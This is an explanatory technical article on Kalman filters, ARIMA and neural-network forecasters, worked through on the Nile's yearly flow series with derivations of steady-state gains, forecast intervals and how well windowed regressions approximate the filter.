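# Kalman filters and learned models for time-series forecasting: when simple methods stay competitive

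## How forecasts are made and judged

A time series is a set of measurements of one quantity at successive times, such as a river's flow each year, a shop's sales each day or an aircraft's position several times a second. Forecasting means estimating later values from earlier ones. The older methods consist of a few equations with a handful of adjustable numbers. One of the best known is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kalman introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems* (1960). It estimates hidden quantities from noisy measurements and predicts the next measurement. Machine-learning researchers now train neural networks, often with millions of parameters, for the same purpose. They usually compare a new network with a baseline, a simple method that the network must beat to count as an improvement, and the baseline is often a Kalman filter. The networks do not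 always do better than the baseline, and the result depends on the data, the horizon (how many steps ahead the forecast reaches) and how carefully the researchers set up the baseline.

### States and measurements

Filtering means estimating a system's current state, and forecasting means estimating its future state. A forecast has to start from some estimate of the present. For example, a radar operator with a noisy reading of an aircraft's position first needs a better estimate of its current position and speed, and can then project that estimate forward. Smoothing revises estimates of past states using later measurements. A smoothed curve may follow the data closely, but that is not evidence of forecasting skill, because smoothing uses information a forecaster would not have had.

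The Kalman filter works on a linear state-space model, which has two equations:

x(t+1) = F x(t) + w(t)

y(t) = H x(t) + v(t)

Here x(t) is the state, a list of the hidden quantities at time t, and y(t) is the measurement. The next state is the matrix F times the present state, plus a random change w(t) called the process noise. The matrix H picks out or combines the parts of the state that the instrument measures, and v(t) is the measurement noise. The covariance matrices Q, for the process noise, and R, for the measurement noise, describe how large these random terms tend to be and how their components vary together.

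For a car on a straight road with a satellite receiver, the state holds the car's position and speed. F adds the distance covered in one time step to the position and leaves the speed unchanged. H selects the position, because the receiver measures only that. The process noise stands for braking and accelerating, which the equations leave out, and the measurement noise stands for the receiver's error.

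### The predict and update steps

The filter keeps two things in memory: an estimate of the state, x̂, and the covariance of that estimate's error, P. In the notation below, x̂(t|t−1) is the estimate for time t from measurements up to time t−1, and x̂(t|t) is the estimate after the measurement at time t has come in. Shlezinger, Revach and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Aided Kalman Filters*, a tutorial on combining filters with neural networks, lay out the calculation in the usual two steps. The predict step moves everything forward by one time step:

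x̂(t|t−1) = F x̂(t−1|t−1)

P(t|t−1) = F P(t−1|t−1) Fᵀ + Q

The first line applies the model's equation of motion to the old estimate. The second does the same for the uncertainty and adds Q, because the state can change at random during the step. The filter uses these results to compute a forecast of the measurement, ŷ(t|t−1) = H x̂(t|t−1), and the covariance of that forecast's error, S(t) = H P(t|t−1) Hᵀ + R.

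The update step begins when the measurement arrives:

e(t) = y(t) − ŷ(t|t−1)

K(t) = P(t|t−1) Hᵀ S(t)⁻¹

x̂(t|t) = x̂(t|t−1) + K(t) e(t)

P(t|t) = P(t|t−1) − K(t) S(t) K(t)ᵀ

The innovation e(t) is the difference between the measurement and its forecast. The Kalman gain K(t) sets the share of the innovation that the filter adds to its estimate. The last line lowers the uncertainty to account for the new measurement.

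An example with a single hidden number shows why the gain depends on Q and R. Suppose F and H both equal 1, so the number just drifts. The current estimate is 10 with an error variance of 3, Q is 1 and R is 12. The predict step leaves the estimate at 10 and raises the variance to 4. A measurement of 14 then arrives, so the innovation is 4. The gain is 4 / (4 + 12) = 0.25, the estimate moves to 11, and the variance falls back to 3, so every later step has the same gain. If Q were 9 instead, meaning the hidden number moves much more, the predicted variance would be 12, the gain 12 / (12 + 12) = 0.5, and the new estimate 12. A larger Q raises the gain because old information becomes outdated faster, and a larger R lowers it because each measurement is less informative.

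When the state has several components, the gain has an entry for each. The car's receiver doesn't measure speed, but the filter can estimate it because P includes how errors in speed and position vary together. If the car is repeatedly ahead of its predicted position, the update raises the estimates of both speed and position.

To forecast several steps ahead, the filter repeats the predict step with no updates in between, so the forecast for horizon h is H Fʰ x̂(t|t). Each repetition adds Q to the uncertainty and applies F again, so a small error in F can grow with the horizon. The filter needs very little memory because it stores only the latest estimate and its covariance instead of the whole past, and the work per step stays the same however long the series grows.

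The equations for P, S and K contain no measurements, so anyone who knows the four matrices and the starting covariance can compute every gain before the first measurement arrives. The filter's reported uncertainty therefore depends only on the assumed matrices, and it will not widen by itself when the forecasts start to go wrong.

### When the filter is optimal

Suppose that F, H, Q and R are known and correct, and that the starting estimate has a known error covariance. Suppose also that both noises have zero mean, are white (uncorrelated from one step to the next) and are uncorrelated with each other. Then no other linear estimator, meaning a weighted sum of the measurements, has a lower mean squared error than the Kalman filter. Kalman's proof uses orthogonal projection. The error of the best linear estimate must be uncorrelated with every measurement it uses, because any remaining correlation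 would allow a linear correction that reduces the error. If the noises and the starting error are also Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), the filter has the lowest mean squared error of any estimator, linear or not.

Textbooks and papers often confuse two results: the Kalman filter is the best linear estimator even without Gaussian noise, and it is the best of all estimators when the noise is Gaussian. In *Gaussianity and the Kalman Filter*, Uhlmann and Julier (2022) collected thirteen published statements suggesting that the filter requires Gaussian noise. They argue that this has led people to dismiss it in favour of more complicated methods with weaker guarantees. They are right that the filter needs only means and covariances, but their claim that it minimises mean squared error without any Gaussian assumption is true in general only among linear estimators. *An Elementary Introduction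 to Kalman Filtering* (2017) notes that a nonlinear estimator may do better if the noise is not Gaussian.

A sensor may usually be off by about one metre but, once in a hundred readings, by about a hundred. The variance of its error is then roughly 101, so a filter with the correct R treats every reading as if its typical error were ten metres. It gives too little weight to the good readings and too much to the bad ones. No other fixed weighting does better on average, but a nonlinear rule that discards any reading a hundred metres from the forecast does far better. Learned models therefore have room to improve on the filter here, even when the system's motion is perfectly linear.

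If the noise is Gaussian, P also describes the complete distribution of the error, so the filter can give the probability that the car is within one metre of its estimated position. Without the Gaussian assumption, P gives only the expected squared error. Uhlmann and Julier point out that almost no real application meets the stricter conditions, and that the least-squares derivation still works when covariances are deliberately set too large. The filter is then no longer optimal, but its reported covariance remains an upper bound on the true one.

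In practice, the harder condition to meet is that the matrices are correct. Shlezinger and colleagues observe that the filter performs considerably worse when the assumed model differs from the true system, a problem usually called model mismatch. For a moving vehicle, F and H come from physics and the choice of sensor, and the sensor manufacturer's tests may supply R. Q is usually harder to determine because it represents everything the equations leave out. Sales and river flows have no known law of motion, so the analyst assumes a simple structure, such as a slowly changing level with a trend, and fits the unknown parameters to past data.

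The standard way to fit them is maximum likelihood, and the filter itself does most of the work. For a single measured series under Gaussian noise, the log-likelihood of the data is

log L = −½ Σ [ log(2π S(t)) + e(t)² / S(t) ]

where the sum runs over all past time steps. A computer runs the filter through the past data with trial values of Q and R, computes this sum from the innovations, adjusts the values and repeats until the sum stops rising. The second term penalises forecast errors that are large compared with the uncertainty the filter reported. The first term penalises large reported uncertainty, which prevents the procedure from excusing every error by inflating S. The true states never enter the formula, so the method works for series in which nobody will ever observe them. The innovations also provide a check afterwards. If the model is right they look like white noise, and a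 visible pattern in them means that the model has missed something predictable.

### From Kalman's paper to Apollo

Thorvald Thiele and Peter Swerling had developed similar algorithms before Kalman, but engineers adopted Kalman's version. McGee and Schmidt (1985), in *Discovery of the Kalman Filter as a Practical Tool for Aerospace*, trace the first publicly known application to NASA's Ames Research Center in the early 1960s, where engineers were studying navigation for the Apollo capsule. Stanley Schmidt, who headed the Dynamic Analysis Branch there, had to work out how a spacecraft could find its position on the way to the Moon. According to a 2019 NASA feature, he invited Kalman to lecture at Ames and saw the start of a solution in the lecture.

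Kalman's theory applied to linear systems, but the equations of spaceflight are nonlinear. Smith, Schmidt and McGee (1962), in *Application of Statistical Filter Theory to the Optimal Estimation of Position*, used a state of three numbers for position and three for velocity, with measurements of angles in space. They replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation around a reference trajectory and tested the scheme in computer simulation. They argued for a linear estimator partly because the system had to run on board, so that the crew would not depend on a radio link to Earth, and a linear calculation was probably the simplest for a small computer. Squared error also suited the purpose because an error in the estimate leads to a proportional error in the course correction, which wastes fuel.

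This work grew into the extended Kalman filter, which handles nonlinear systems by linearising them. The later square-root form overcame numerical problems caused by the short word length of on-board computers. Engineers first flew it on an airborne computer in 1972, according to McGee and Schmidt.

### Learned forecasters

A neural network replaces the assumed equations with a flexible function whose parameters are learned by gradient descent. This procedure compares the network's forecasts with the values that followed and adjusts the parameters in small steps to reduce the error.

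Recurrent networks are the closest in structure to the Kalman filter, because they also carry a state from one step to the next. In the basic form, the state is h(t) = φ(A h(t−1) + B y(t) + b), where y(t) is the observation, φ is a fixed nonlinear function, and A, B and b are learned in training. A further layer turns h(t) into a forecast. The entries of h(t) have no assigned meaning, such as position or speed, and the network keeps no covariance for them. Widely used versions, such as the long short-term memory network, add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old state is kept and how much new input enters. A gate acts much like the Kalman gain, but it depends on the observed values, so it can learn to ignore an outlier, which the gain of an ordinary Kalman filter cannot do.

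A transformer takes in a window of the most recent observations all at once and carries no state from one forecast to the next. The network turns each observation, or each short run of observations, into a vector called a token. In a step called attention, it replaces each token with a weighted average over the tokens in the window, computing the weights from the tokens' contents. The token for last Monday may get a large weight in the average for this Monday, if training has shown that this helps. Many transformers for forecasting output the whole horizon at once, which avoids feeding forecasts back in as inputs. The drawbacks are that observations from before the window have no effect on the forecast, and that the computation for standard attention grows with the square of the number of tokens.

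Structured state-space models, of which Mamba is the best known, return to a recursion. Each layer computes x(t) = A x(t−1) + B u(t), where u(t) is the layer's input, and gives C x(t) as output. The Kalman filter has the same form. Substituting the predict step into the update step gives

x̂(t|t) = (I − K H) F x̂(t−1|t−1) + K y(t)

where I is the identity matrix. Once the gain has settled, the filter is a linear recursion with A = (I − K H) F and B = K. The filter derives these two matrices from F, H, Q and R, whereas the network learns A, B and C directly, stacks many such layers and puts nonlinear functions between them. In Mamba some of the matrices also vary with the input. What the network lacks is any separate account of process noise and measurement noise, and so it has no error covariance to report unless its designers add a way of producing one.

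Shlezinger and colleagues list the usual drawbacks of replacing a filter with a deep network. The network needs large training sets and more computing power, its outputs are hard to explain, and it tends to adapt poorly when the data change and to give weak estimates of its own uncertainty. The need for data also explains why forecasters distinguish local models from global ones. A local model is fitted to each series separately, and a filter with two unknown variances can be fitted to a few dozen observations. A global model has one set of parameters trained on many series, so a shop with ten thousand products can train one large network on all of them even if each product has only a short history. The gain depends on the series having something in common. Developers of pretrained forecasting models extend this idea by training one network on a very large and mixed collection of series,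 so that users can apply it to new ones without further training.

### Baselines

The naive forecast repeats the last observed value at every horizon. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple demand forecasts, explains that this is optimal for a random walk, a series whose steps are pure chance. On a strongly seasonal series, the naive forecast always lags behind the season. The seasonal naive forecast corrects this by repeating the value from one season earlier, so for sales with a weekly pattern, next Monday's forecast is last Monday's sales. Two other common baselines are the mean of all past values and the drift method, which extends the line from the first observation to the last. *Some simple forecasting methods*, a section of another textbook, notes that one of these methods will sometimes be the best available.

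The Kalman filter in the worked example above, which tracks a single drifting number, reduces to these baselines in special cases. When R is zero, the gain is 1 and the filter becomes the naive forecast. When Q is zero and nothing is known about the starting value, the gain at observation t is 1/t and the estimate is the running mean. When both are positive, the gain settles to a constant between 0 and 1, and the filter becomes exponential smoothing, which moves a running level a fixed fraction of the way toward each new value.

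ARIMA, short for autoregressive integrated moving average, is the other classical standard. The method first takes differences between successive values, d times over, until the series no longer wanders. It then models each differenced value z(t) as a linear combination of the last p values and the last q forecast errors:

z(t) = c + φ₁ z(t−1) + … + φₚ z(t−p) + ε(t) + θ₁ ε(t−1) + … + θ_q ε(t−q)

Here ε(t) is the new random error, and fitting estimates c, the φ's and the θ's. Seasonal versions add terms from one or more seasons back. Software usually chooses p, d and q automatically for each series, which makes ARIMA a local model that takes little effort to run. Any ARIMA model can be written in state-space form, and many programs use a Kalman filter to compute its likelihood.

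### Measuring the error

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between forecasts and outcomes, and the mean absolute error (MAE) is the average of the absolute differences. Errors of 1, 1 and 10 give an MSE of 34 and an MAE of 4, because squaring gives the largest error most of the weight. The best forecast also depends on the measure, since the mean of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The mean and median can be far apart for lopsided data, such as the sales of a slow-moving product. A method fitted for one measure is therefore at a disadvantage when scored on the other.

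Both measures carry the units of the data, which makes it hard to average them over a river and a shop. Percentage errors avoid that problem but fail when the series contains zeros. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, tried the usual measures on three ordinary series: one from a forecasting competition, the monthly stock returns of Disney, and the monthly sales of a lubricant. Most of the measures gave infinite or undefined values somewhere. Only their own proposal, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), worked for all three. For a series with T past observations and a forecast over h steps,

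MASE = [ (1/h) Σⱼ |y(T+j) − ŷ(T+j)| ] / [ (1/(T−m)) Σₜ |y(t) − y(t−m)| ]

where j runs from 1 to h and t from m+1 to T. The number m is the length of the season, or 1 if there is none. The top is the mean absolute error of the forecast. The bottom is the mean absolute error that the one-step naive forecast, or the seasonal naive forecast, would have made on the past data. The ratio has no units, and it is undefined only if the bottom is zero, which for m = 1 means that the past values are all identical.

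A MASE of 2 means that the forecast errors were on average about twice as large as the naive method's errors on the past data, not its errors over the forecast period. Suppose the past values are 10, 12, 11 and 14, so the naive errors are 2, 1 and 3, with a mean of 2. If the next two values are 16 and 18, the naive forecast of 14 misses by 2 and 4, and its own MASE is 1.5. At long horizons, a method with a MASE above 1 may therefore still beat the naive forecast, and a fair comparison needs the naive forecast's score too.

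All these measures are informative about forecasting only if the test data played no part in the fitting. A model with enough parameters can fit its training data as closely as one likes. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* therefore treats errors on the fitted data as an unreliable guide to future errors, and recommends splitting the data into training and test parts. For time series, the test part must come later in time, because a random split would let the model train on values from after the ones it has to forecast. Since a single test period may be unusually easy or hard, careful studies repeatedly move the forecast's starting point forward and average the results. They also use a third stretch of data between the other two, the validation set, to make choices such as the size of a network.

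The Kalman filter baseline should be fitted to the data as carefully as the network. Its noise covariances, Q and R, are parameters just as the network's weights are. If a researcher trains the network but guesses Q and R, the comparison mixes the effect of fitting with the effect of the network.

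## The Nile's yearly flow, forecast by a Kalman filter

James Durbin and Siem Jan Koopman, in their textbook on state-space methods, teach the Kalman filter using the Nile's yearly flow at Aswan from 1871 to 1970, a series of 100 values with no seasonal pattern. The analyst has to estimate the filter's two noise variances from the flows. *Flow of the River Nile*, the data's help page in the statistics language R, gives the unit as 100 million cubic metres, so the first value, 1120, means 112 billion cubic metres.

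### The local-level model

The local-level model treats each year's flow as a hidden level plus noise, and lets the level drift at random:

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + w(t)

y(t) = μ(t) + v(t)

The state is the single number μ(t), so F and H both equal 1. Q is the variance of w(t) and R is the variance of v(t). Calling v(t) "measurement noise" is a little misleading here, because it covers everything that affects only one year, including unusually wet or dry seasons and gauge errors.

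Maximum likelihood gives estimates of the two variances, R and Q. *7.10 Stochastic level model*, a section of an online guide to fitting such models, reports R = 15,099 and Q = 1,469, using the standard function in the R programming language. *SsfPack 2.0* (Koopman, Shephard and Doornik, 1998), a software manual, reports 15,135 and 1,491. The estimates differ slightly because the programs treat the unknown starting level differently.

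The level before 1871 is unknown, so the filter starts with a practically infinite variance. The first gain is therefore 1, and the first estimate is the first flow, 1120, with variance 15,099. For 1872, the predict step adds Q, which raises the variance to 16,568. The gain is 16,568 / (16,568 + 15,099) = 0.52, so the filter adds about half of the innovation of 40 to its estimate, giving 1140.9. The first five years are as follows.

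| Year | Flow | Forecast | Innovation | Gain | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 1120 | none | none | 1 | 1120.0 |
| 1872 | 1160 | 1120.0 | 40.0 | 0.52 | 1140.9 |
| 1873 | 963 | 1140.9 | −177.9 | 0.38 | 1072.8 |
| 1874 | 1210 | 1072.8 | 137.2 | 0.32 | 1117.3 |
| 1875 | 1160 | 1117.3 | 42.7 | 0.30 | 1130.0 |

The gain falls because the estimate rests on more years of data, so each new flow adds less. It does not fall to zero, because the level keeps drifting and old flows become less informative. The gain reaches 0.268 by 1880 and barely changes after that.

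### The steady-state gain and exponential smoothing

The limit follows from the two variances. With one hidden number, the update step leaves a variance of K R, and the next predict step turns that into K R + Q. The gain has settled when this predicted variance, call it P, reproduces itself from year to year:

P = K R + Q, where K = P / (P + R)

Write q for the ratio Q/R. The second equation gives P/R = K / (1 − K). Dividing the first by R then gives K / (1 − K) = K + q, or K² + qK − q = 0. The positive solution is

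K = ½ [ √(q² + 4q) − q ]

For the Nile, q is 1,469 / 15,099 = 0.097 and the gain K is 0.267. The forecasts depend only on the ratio q, so doubling both variances would widen the intervals without changing the forecasts. The differences between the programs' fits above also have little effect on the forecasts, since the gains are 0.267 and 0.268.

With a constant gain, the update becomes

new estimate = K × (new flow) + (1 − K) × (old estimate)

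This is simple exponential smoothing, with K as the smoothing constant. Each flow enters with a weight of 0.267, which then shrinks by a factor of 0.733 every year. Forecasters used the rule before anyone had a model to justify it. The economist Milton Friedman, for instance, used such an average of past incomes to estimate the income that consumers expect to last. In 1960 John Muth showed that the rule is optimal for a random walk with added noise, which is the local-level model. He also showed that the best forecast for next year is then the best forecast for every later year, because each is an estimate of the same lasting component.

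*Local Level Model*, a lecture by Koopman (2016), shows that the yearly changes under this model follow a moving average of order one, so the series is ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = K − 1. It also shows that the correlation between one year's change and the next is −1/(q + 2). For the Nile that is −0.48, so a rise in flow tends to be followed by a fall. The naive forecast does not use this correlation. Over the 99 forecasts from 1872 to 1970, the naive method is off by 133 on average and the filter by 114, about 15 percent less. The comparison favors the filter, however, because its variances come from the same 100 flows.

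### Trends and seasons

A level alone cannot describe a series that grows steadily or repeats a yearly pattern. The local linear trend model adds a slope β to the state:

μ(t+1) = μ(t) + β(t) + w(t)

β(t+1) = β(t) + z(t)

The slope also drifts at random, through its own noise z(t). Once the gains settle, the filter becomes the trend version of exponential smoothing that Charles Holt devised in the 1950s, with one smoothing constant for the level and one for the slope. A seasonal pattern needs one state fewer than the number of seasons, because the seasonal effects must sum to about zero over a year. A monthly model with level, slope and season has 13 states but only four variances to estimate. Its exponential smoothing counterpart is the Holt-Winters method.

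Econometricians call these structural time-series models, and Andrew Harvey's 1989 textbook set out the approach. Commandeur, Koopman and Ooms, in *Statistical Software for State Space Methods*, add cycles, explanatory variables and one-off interventions to the components. In Harvey's models each component has its own noise. Rob Hyndman and co-authors instead wrote the whole exponential smoothing family with a single random error per period, which moves the level, slope and season together. This gives each model a likelihood, so a program can fit them all to a series and pick one automatically.

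Extra components do not always help. *The local level model*, a textbook chapter by Commandeur and Koopman (2007), uses the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which rewards a close fit and penalizes each estimated parameter, so a lower score is better. On 34 yearly counts of road deaths in Norway, the local-level model scores −1.52, and adding a slope worsens the score to −1.28. On 192 monthly counts of British drivers killed or seriously injured, letting the level drift improves the score from −0.64 to −1.26, but the remaining errors still have a correlation of 0.54 with those twelve months earlier. This yearly pattern, which a level cannot capture, justifies the seasonal states.

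The Nile results resemble those from the Norwegian case. *6.2 Examples using the Nile river data* compares four models using AICc, the AIC corrected for short series, where lower is better. A constant level scores 1313.2, a straight declining line 1290.9, and the local-level model 1281.8. Adding a steady drift to the local-level model raises the score to 1283.0, so the drift doesn't improve the fit enough to offset the penalty for an extra parameter.

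### Intervals, missing years and memory

The variance tracked by the filter is also used to compute forecast intervals. The estimated level at the end of 1970 is 798, which is the forecast for every later year. The variance of the forecast error at horizon h is K R + hQ + R. The three terms are the variances of the current level estimate, the level's drift over the next h years, and the noise in the forecast year. The 95 percent interval is 798 ± 281 for 1971, ± 360 for 1980 and ± 493 for 2000. Of the 99 past forecasts, four fell outside their intervals (1877, 1899, 1913 and 1916), and about five would be expected. The formula leaves out the uncertainty in Q and R, so the true uncertainty is somewhat larger.

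The Kalman filter needs no special method for missing years. Koopman and colleagues run only the predict step for those years, and they forecast in the same way, by treating future years as missing. An example on R's help page deletes the Nile values for 1891 to 1910 and 1931 to 1950. With the variances above, the estimate stays at its 1890 value of 1026 throughout the first gap, while its variance grows by 1,469 a year. When the 1911 flow of 831 arrives, the gain is 0.70 instead of 0.27, and the estimate drops to 890. With all the data, the filter's estimate for that year is 904. A network that takes a fixed window of inputs would need some rule for filling in the missing values.

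The filter needs little memory, and on a series like this it needs even less once the gain settles. The variance is then constant too, so only the estimate changes.

### The drop of 1899

The local-level model assumes that the level moves by small random steps, with a standard deviation of √1,469, or about 38. But the Nile's flow dropped sharply around 1899, from an average of 1098 in the 28 years up to 1898 to 850 in the 72 years after. SAS's *The ARIMA Procedure*, part of a statistics package's manual, attributes the shift partly to the weather and partly to the start of work on a dam at Aswan.

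At the end of 1898 the filter's estimate was 1133. The flow in 1899 was 774, an innovation of −359, or 2.5 times the standard deviation of 143.5 that the model implies. The next three innovations were −197, −111 and −261. If the model were right, the innovations would be unrelated, and the average of four would be within about 141 of zero 95% of the time, but these four average −232. The estimate did not fall below the new average of 850 until 1905. The filter's variance stayed the same throughout because it does not depend on the data.

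A lasting shift and a single unusual year can both produce a large innovation, and the filter cannot distinguish them from that one innovation. In 1913 the flow was only 456, which gave the largest innovation of the century, −400, and the filter lowered its estimate by 107. The next two innovations were +75 and −67, so the low flow had been a single event and the filter had lowered its estimate too far. In 1899 the filter had the opposite problem and adjusted too slowly to a lasting shift. A constant gain has to be a compromise between these two errors.

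Tests that use the whole series clearly separate the two cases. SAS's *The UCM Procedure* fits the local-level model and finds a level shift of −316 in 1899, with a standard error of 98. SAS's *ARIMA Procedure* fits the ARIMA(0,1,1) form and finds the same shift and a one-off deviation of −404 in 1913. The estimated shift is larger than the difference of 248 between the two averages because the model compares years close to the break, and flows in the 1890s were unusually high.

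The break also explains the fitted value of Q, because most of the movement fitted as drift in the local-level model is this single step. A model with one constant level up to 1898 and another afterwards has no drift, and its noise variance of 15,974 is close to the local-level model's R. Its AICc is about 1260, more than 20 points lower than the local-level model's, even with the date of the break counted as a fitted parameter.

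A forecaster working in 1898 would not have had the full-sample variances. Maximum likelihood on the first 28 flows alone puts Q at zero, and the filter then becomes the running mean of all past flows. Without refitting, the forecaster's estimate at the end of 1907 would still have been 1027, although the flow had averaged 807 over the nine years since the break. The filter with the full-sample variances gave 812. Part of its advantage over simpler rules therefore comes from hindsight, and in practice the analyst has to refit the variances as new forecast errors come in.

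Shorter time steps make the assumption of constant noise harder to defend. *Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Streamflow Models with Application to the Camastra Basin* (2026) models daily flows from 1984 to 2020 with a filter that re-estimates its noise variances as it runs. If those variances are right, the squared innovation divided by its predicted variance should average 1. In one of the study's two scenarios, this ratio averages 0.012 on days below the median flow and 8.4 on the tenth of days with the highest flow. The 95 percent intervals cover 97 percent of all days but only 75 percent of the high-flow days, which matter most for flood forecasting.

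### Two parameters and a hundred flows

The fitted variances limit how much a more flexible model could improve on the filter's Nile forecasts. The filter's one-step error has a standard deviation of 143.5. Even if a forecaster knew this year's level exactly, next year's drift and noise would still produce an error with a standard deviation of √(1,469 + 15,099), or 128.7. So if the local-level model is right, no method that uses only past flows can cut the error by more than about 10 percent.

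A flexible model would also have to learn that small improvement from very little data. Even two parameters are hard to estimate from a series this short. Koopman and colleagues repeat the fit with a Bayesian method, which returns a range of plausible values instead of a single best one. Q averages 1,806 with a standard deviation of 1,065, and R averages 14,125 with a standard deviation of 2,707. With R held at its average, the gain is 0.20 when Q is one standard deviation below its average and 0.36 when it is one above. A basic recurrent network with a state of only eight numbers has 89 parameters to learn from 99 pairs of successive flows. It could fit the past closely, but much of what it fitted would be noise, which would make its forecasts worse. The local-level model avoids this because its form fixes nearly everything, including the pattern of weights on past flows, and the data determine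 only how fast those weights decline.

The assumption that the model is right fails in 1899. A better forecast was possible in principle, using knowledge of the dam or the rainfall upstream, or records from many other rivers that show how often such breaks occur. The Nile's own record up to 1898 contains no comparable drop from which a network could have learned.

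## Replacing the filter with a window of recent values

The Nile filter stores a single estimate that depends on every flow since 1871, whereas many learned forecasters use only a window of the last L observations. Whether such a model can match a Kalman filter depends first on how heavily the filter relies on older observations. We can calculate this reliance from the filter's equations, and for the Nile it is slight once the window covers about ten years.

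### Unrolling the recursion

Once the gain has settled, each update has the form x̂(t|t) = A x̂(t−1|t−1) + K y(t), where A = (I − K H) F. The older estimate on the right obeys the same equation one step earlier. Substituting that equation L − 1 times gives

x̂(t|t) = K y(t) + A K y(t−1) + … + Aᴸ⁻¹ K y(t−L+1) + Aᴸ x̂(t−L|t−L)

The first L terms are a weighted sum of the last L measurements, which a regression could produce just as well. The last term, the remainder, contains the effect of everything older. Multiplying the whole line by H F gives the forecast of the next measurement.

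For the Nile, A is 0.733, so with a window of L years the remainder has a weight of 0.733ᴸ. This is about 21 percent for five years, 4.5 percent for ten and 1 percent for fifteen.

The accuracy loss is much smaller than these shares suggest, because a forecaster who drops the remainder can spread its weight over the flows inside the window. The best way is to run a new filter over the window, starting from an unknown level, as the Nile filter did in 1871. If the local-level model is right, the one-step MSE with these weights is 2.2 percent above the full filter's for a five-year window and 0.1 percent above it for a ten-year window.

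### Equal weights and declining weights

The oldest kind of window is the moving average, which gives the last N flows equal weight. Its error has two sources. Averaging reduces the noise in the individual flows to R/N, so a longer window helps. But the level has drifted since those flows, and a longer window contains more outdated ones. The latest year's drift is missing from all N flows, the previous year's from N − 1 of them, and so on back to the first. Adding the squares of these shares gives the error in next year's level, in units of the measurement variance R:

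1/N + q (N + 1)(2N + 1) / (6N)

With q = 0.097, this is smallest at N = 6, where it equals 0.413. The noise in the forecast year adds 1, so the best moving average has a one-step MSE of 1.413 R, about 3.5 percent above the filter's 1.364 R. The naive forecast, which is the case N = 1, has an MSE about 54 percent above the filter's. The table gives the extra MSE relative to the full filter for several window lengths.

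| Years in the window | Filter's weight on older flows | Extra MSE, best weights | Extra MSE, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 54% | 54% |
| 3 | 39% | 8.5% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 21% | 2.2% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 16% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 0.1% | 8.1% |
| 15 | 1% | under 0.01% | 17% |

With three years of data, equal weights are almost as good as the best ones. The difference appears in longer windows, where the moving average gives a flow from fifteen years ago the same weight as last year's. The choice of N therefore matters for a moving average, although any window from four to seven years comes within about 5 percent of the filter here. With declining weights, lengthening the window does no harm as long as the weights are known.

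### The decay theorem

The Nile's weights decline because the level drifts. *On-Line Learning of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kozdoba, Marecek and colleagues, 2018) proves that the same happens in a large class of linear systems. It considers a single measured series and an observable system, meaning that enough noise-free measurements would determine the whole state. Process noise must disturb the state in every direction, so that no combination of its components evolves without random change. Then for any tolerance, there is a window length and a fixed set of weights whose forecasts stay within that tolerance of the filter's after a starting period. The measurements must be bounded but need not come from the assumed system, so the regression can match the filter's forecasts this closely even on data that the filter's model describes poorly.

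The proof follows the remainder backwards in time. Let c be a list of weights on the components of the state, and let V(c) = cᵀ P c, where P is the settled covariance of the predicted state. V(c) is the filter's error variance for that combination of components. Going back one more step replaces c by c′ = (I − K H)ᵀ Fᵀ c, and the equations for P give

V(c′) = V(c) − cᵀ Q c − R (cᵀ F K)²

Neither of the subtracted terms can be negative, so V never grows. If Q is positive in every direction, some κ > 0 satisfies cᵀ Q c ≥ κ V(c) for every c. Each step back then multiplies V by at most 1 − κ, so the weight on the old state estimate falls exponentially. For the Nile, κ = Q/P = 0.267, so the theorem guarantees that each year back multiplies V by at most 0.733. The actual factor is 0.733², or 0.537, because the bound ignores the last term.

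The proof holds even if the effects of past changes never fade. In the local-level model, F is 1, so a change in the level lasts forever. The filter can still drop old flows because newer ones already reflect the change.

Without process noise the result can fail completely. In an example from Kozdoba and colleagues, the level is constant and only the measurements are noisy, so the filter is the running mean. As the series grows, the total weight on any fixed window shrinks toward zero, and the remainder makes up nearly all of the forecast. The same happens when the state rotates by a fixed angle at each step with no noise, which describes a wave of constant height and period. A forecaster of the Nile in 1898, whose estimate of Q was zero, would have been in the constant-level case.

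Even when a window cannot reproduce the filter, it can forecast nearly as well. If the level is constant, the mean of the last L values has a one-step MSE of R (1 + 1/L), while the MSE of the full mean approaches R as the series grows. The gap between them therefore approaches 10 percent for a window of ten values and 1 percent for a window of a hundred.

Between these extremes, the decay slows as the process noise gets smaller. If the Nile's gain were 0.05 instead of 0.267, the window would have to cover 90 years instead of 15 before the weight on older flows fell to 1 percent. Kozdoba and colleagues simulated a system with two components, one that keeps 99.9 percent of its value from step to step and one that keeps half, and cut the true filter down to its two most recent measurements. This did clearly better than the naive forecast and somewhat worse than the full filter, and the gap narrowed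 as they increased the process noise. Their condition that noise must reach every direction is stricter than necessary. In *No-Regret Prediction in Marginally Stable Systems*, Ghai, Lee and colleagues (2020) assume only that the noise eventually reaches every component through F, as when random changes in a slope feed into the level.

### What a long window costs

The weights so far have come from a known model. Without one, a forecaster can estimate them by regressing each value on the L values before it. Estimating L weights by least squares from n observations raises the one-step MSE by roughly the fraction L/n. With a hundred flows, estimating ten weights adds about 10 percent, far more than the 2 percent gained by lengthening the window from five years to ten. When the losses from estimation and from a short window are added together, a fitted regression for the Nile does best with five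 or six years, at about 7 percent above the ideal filter. The six-year moving average has no weights to fit and is only 3.5 percent above. Estimating the filter's single ratio, q, adds roughly 1 percent.

The filter comes out ahead in this calculation only because the series is short. With 10,000 observations, estimating ten weights raises the mean squared forecast error by about 0.1 percent. The regression also has the advantage of not assuming a local level or any other particular structure. It is easier to fit too, because least squares has a single solution, while the likelihood of a general state-space model can have several local maxima.

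Several theoretical papers quantify the trade-off for systems with unknown matrices. Lee and Zhang (2019), in *Robust guarantees for learning an autoregressive filter*, unroll the filter in the same way and show that the required window grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly the filter's weights decay, but only logarithmically as the tolerance shrinks. They also study how much data the fit needs. Ordinary least squares gives weights that work well for random inputs, but its guarantee for the worst possible input is weaker than the best achievable by a factor that grows with the square root of the window. They add a second optimisation step to remove this factor.

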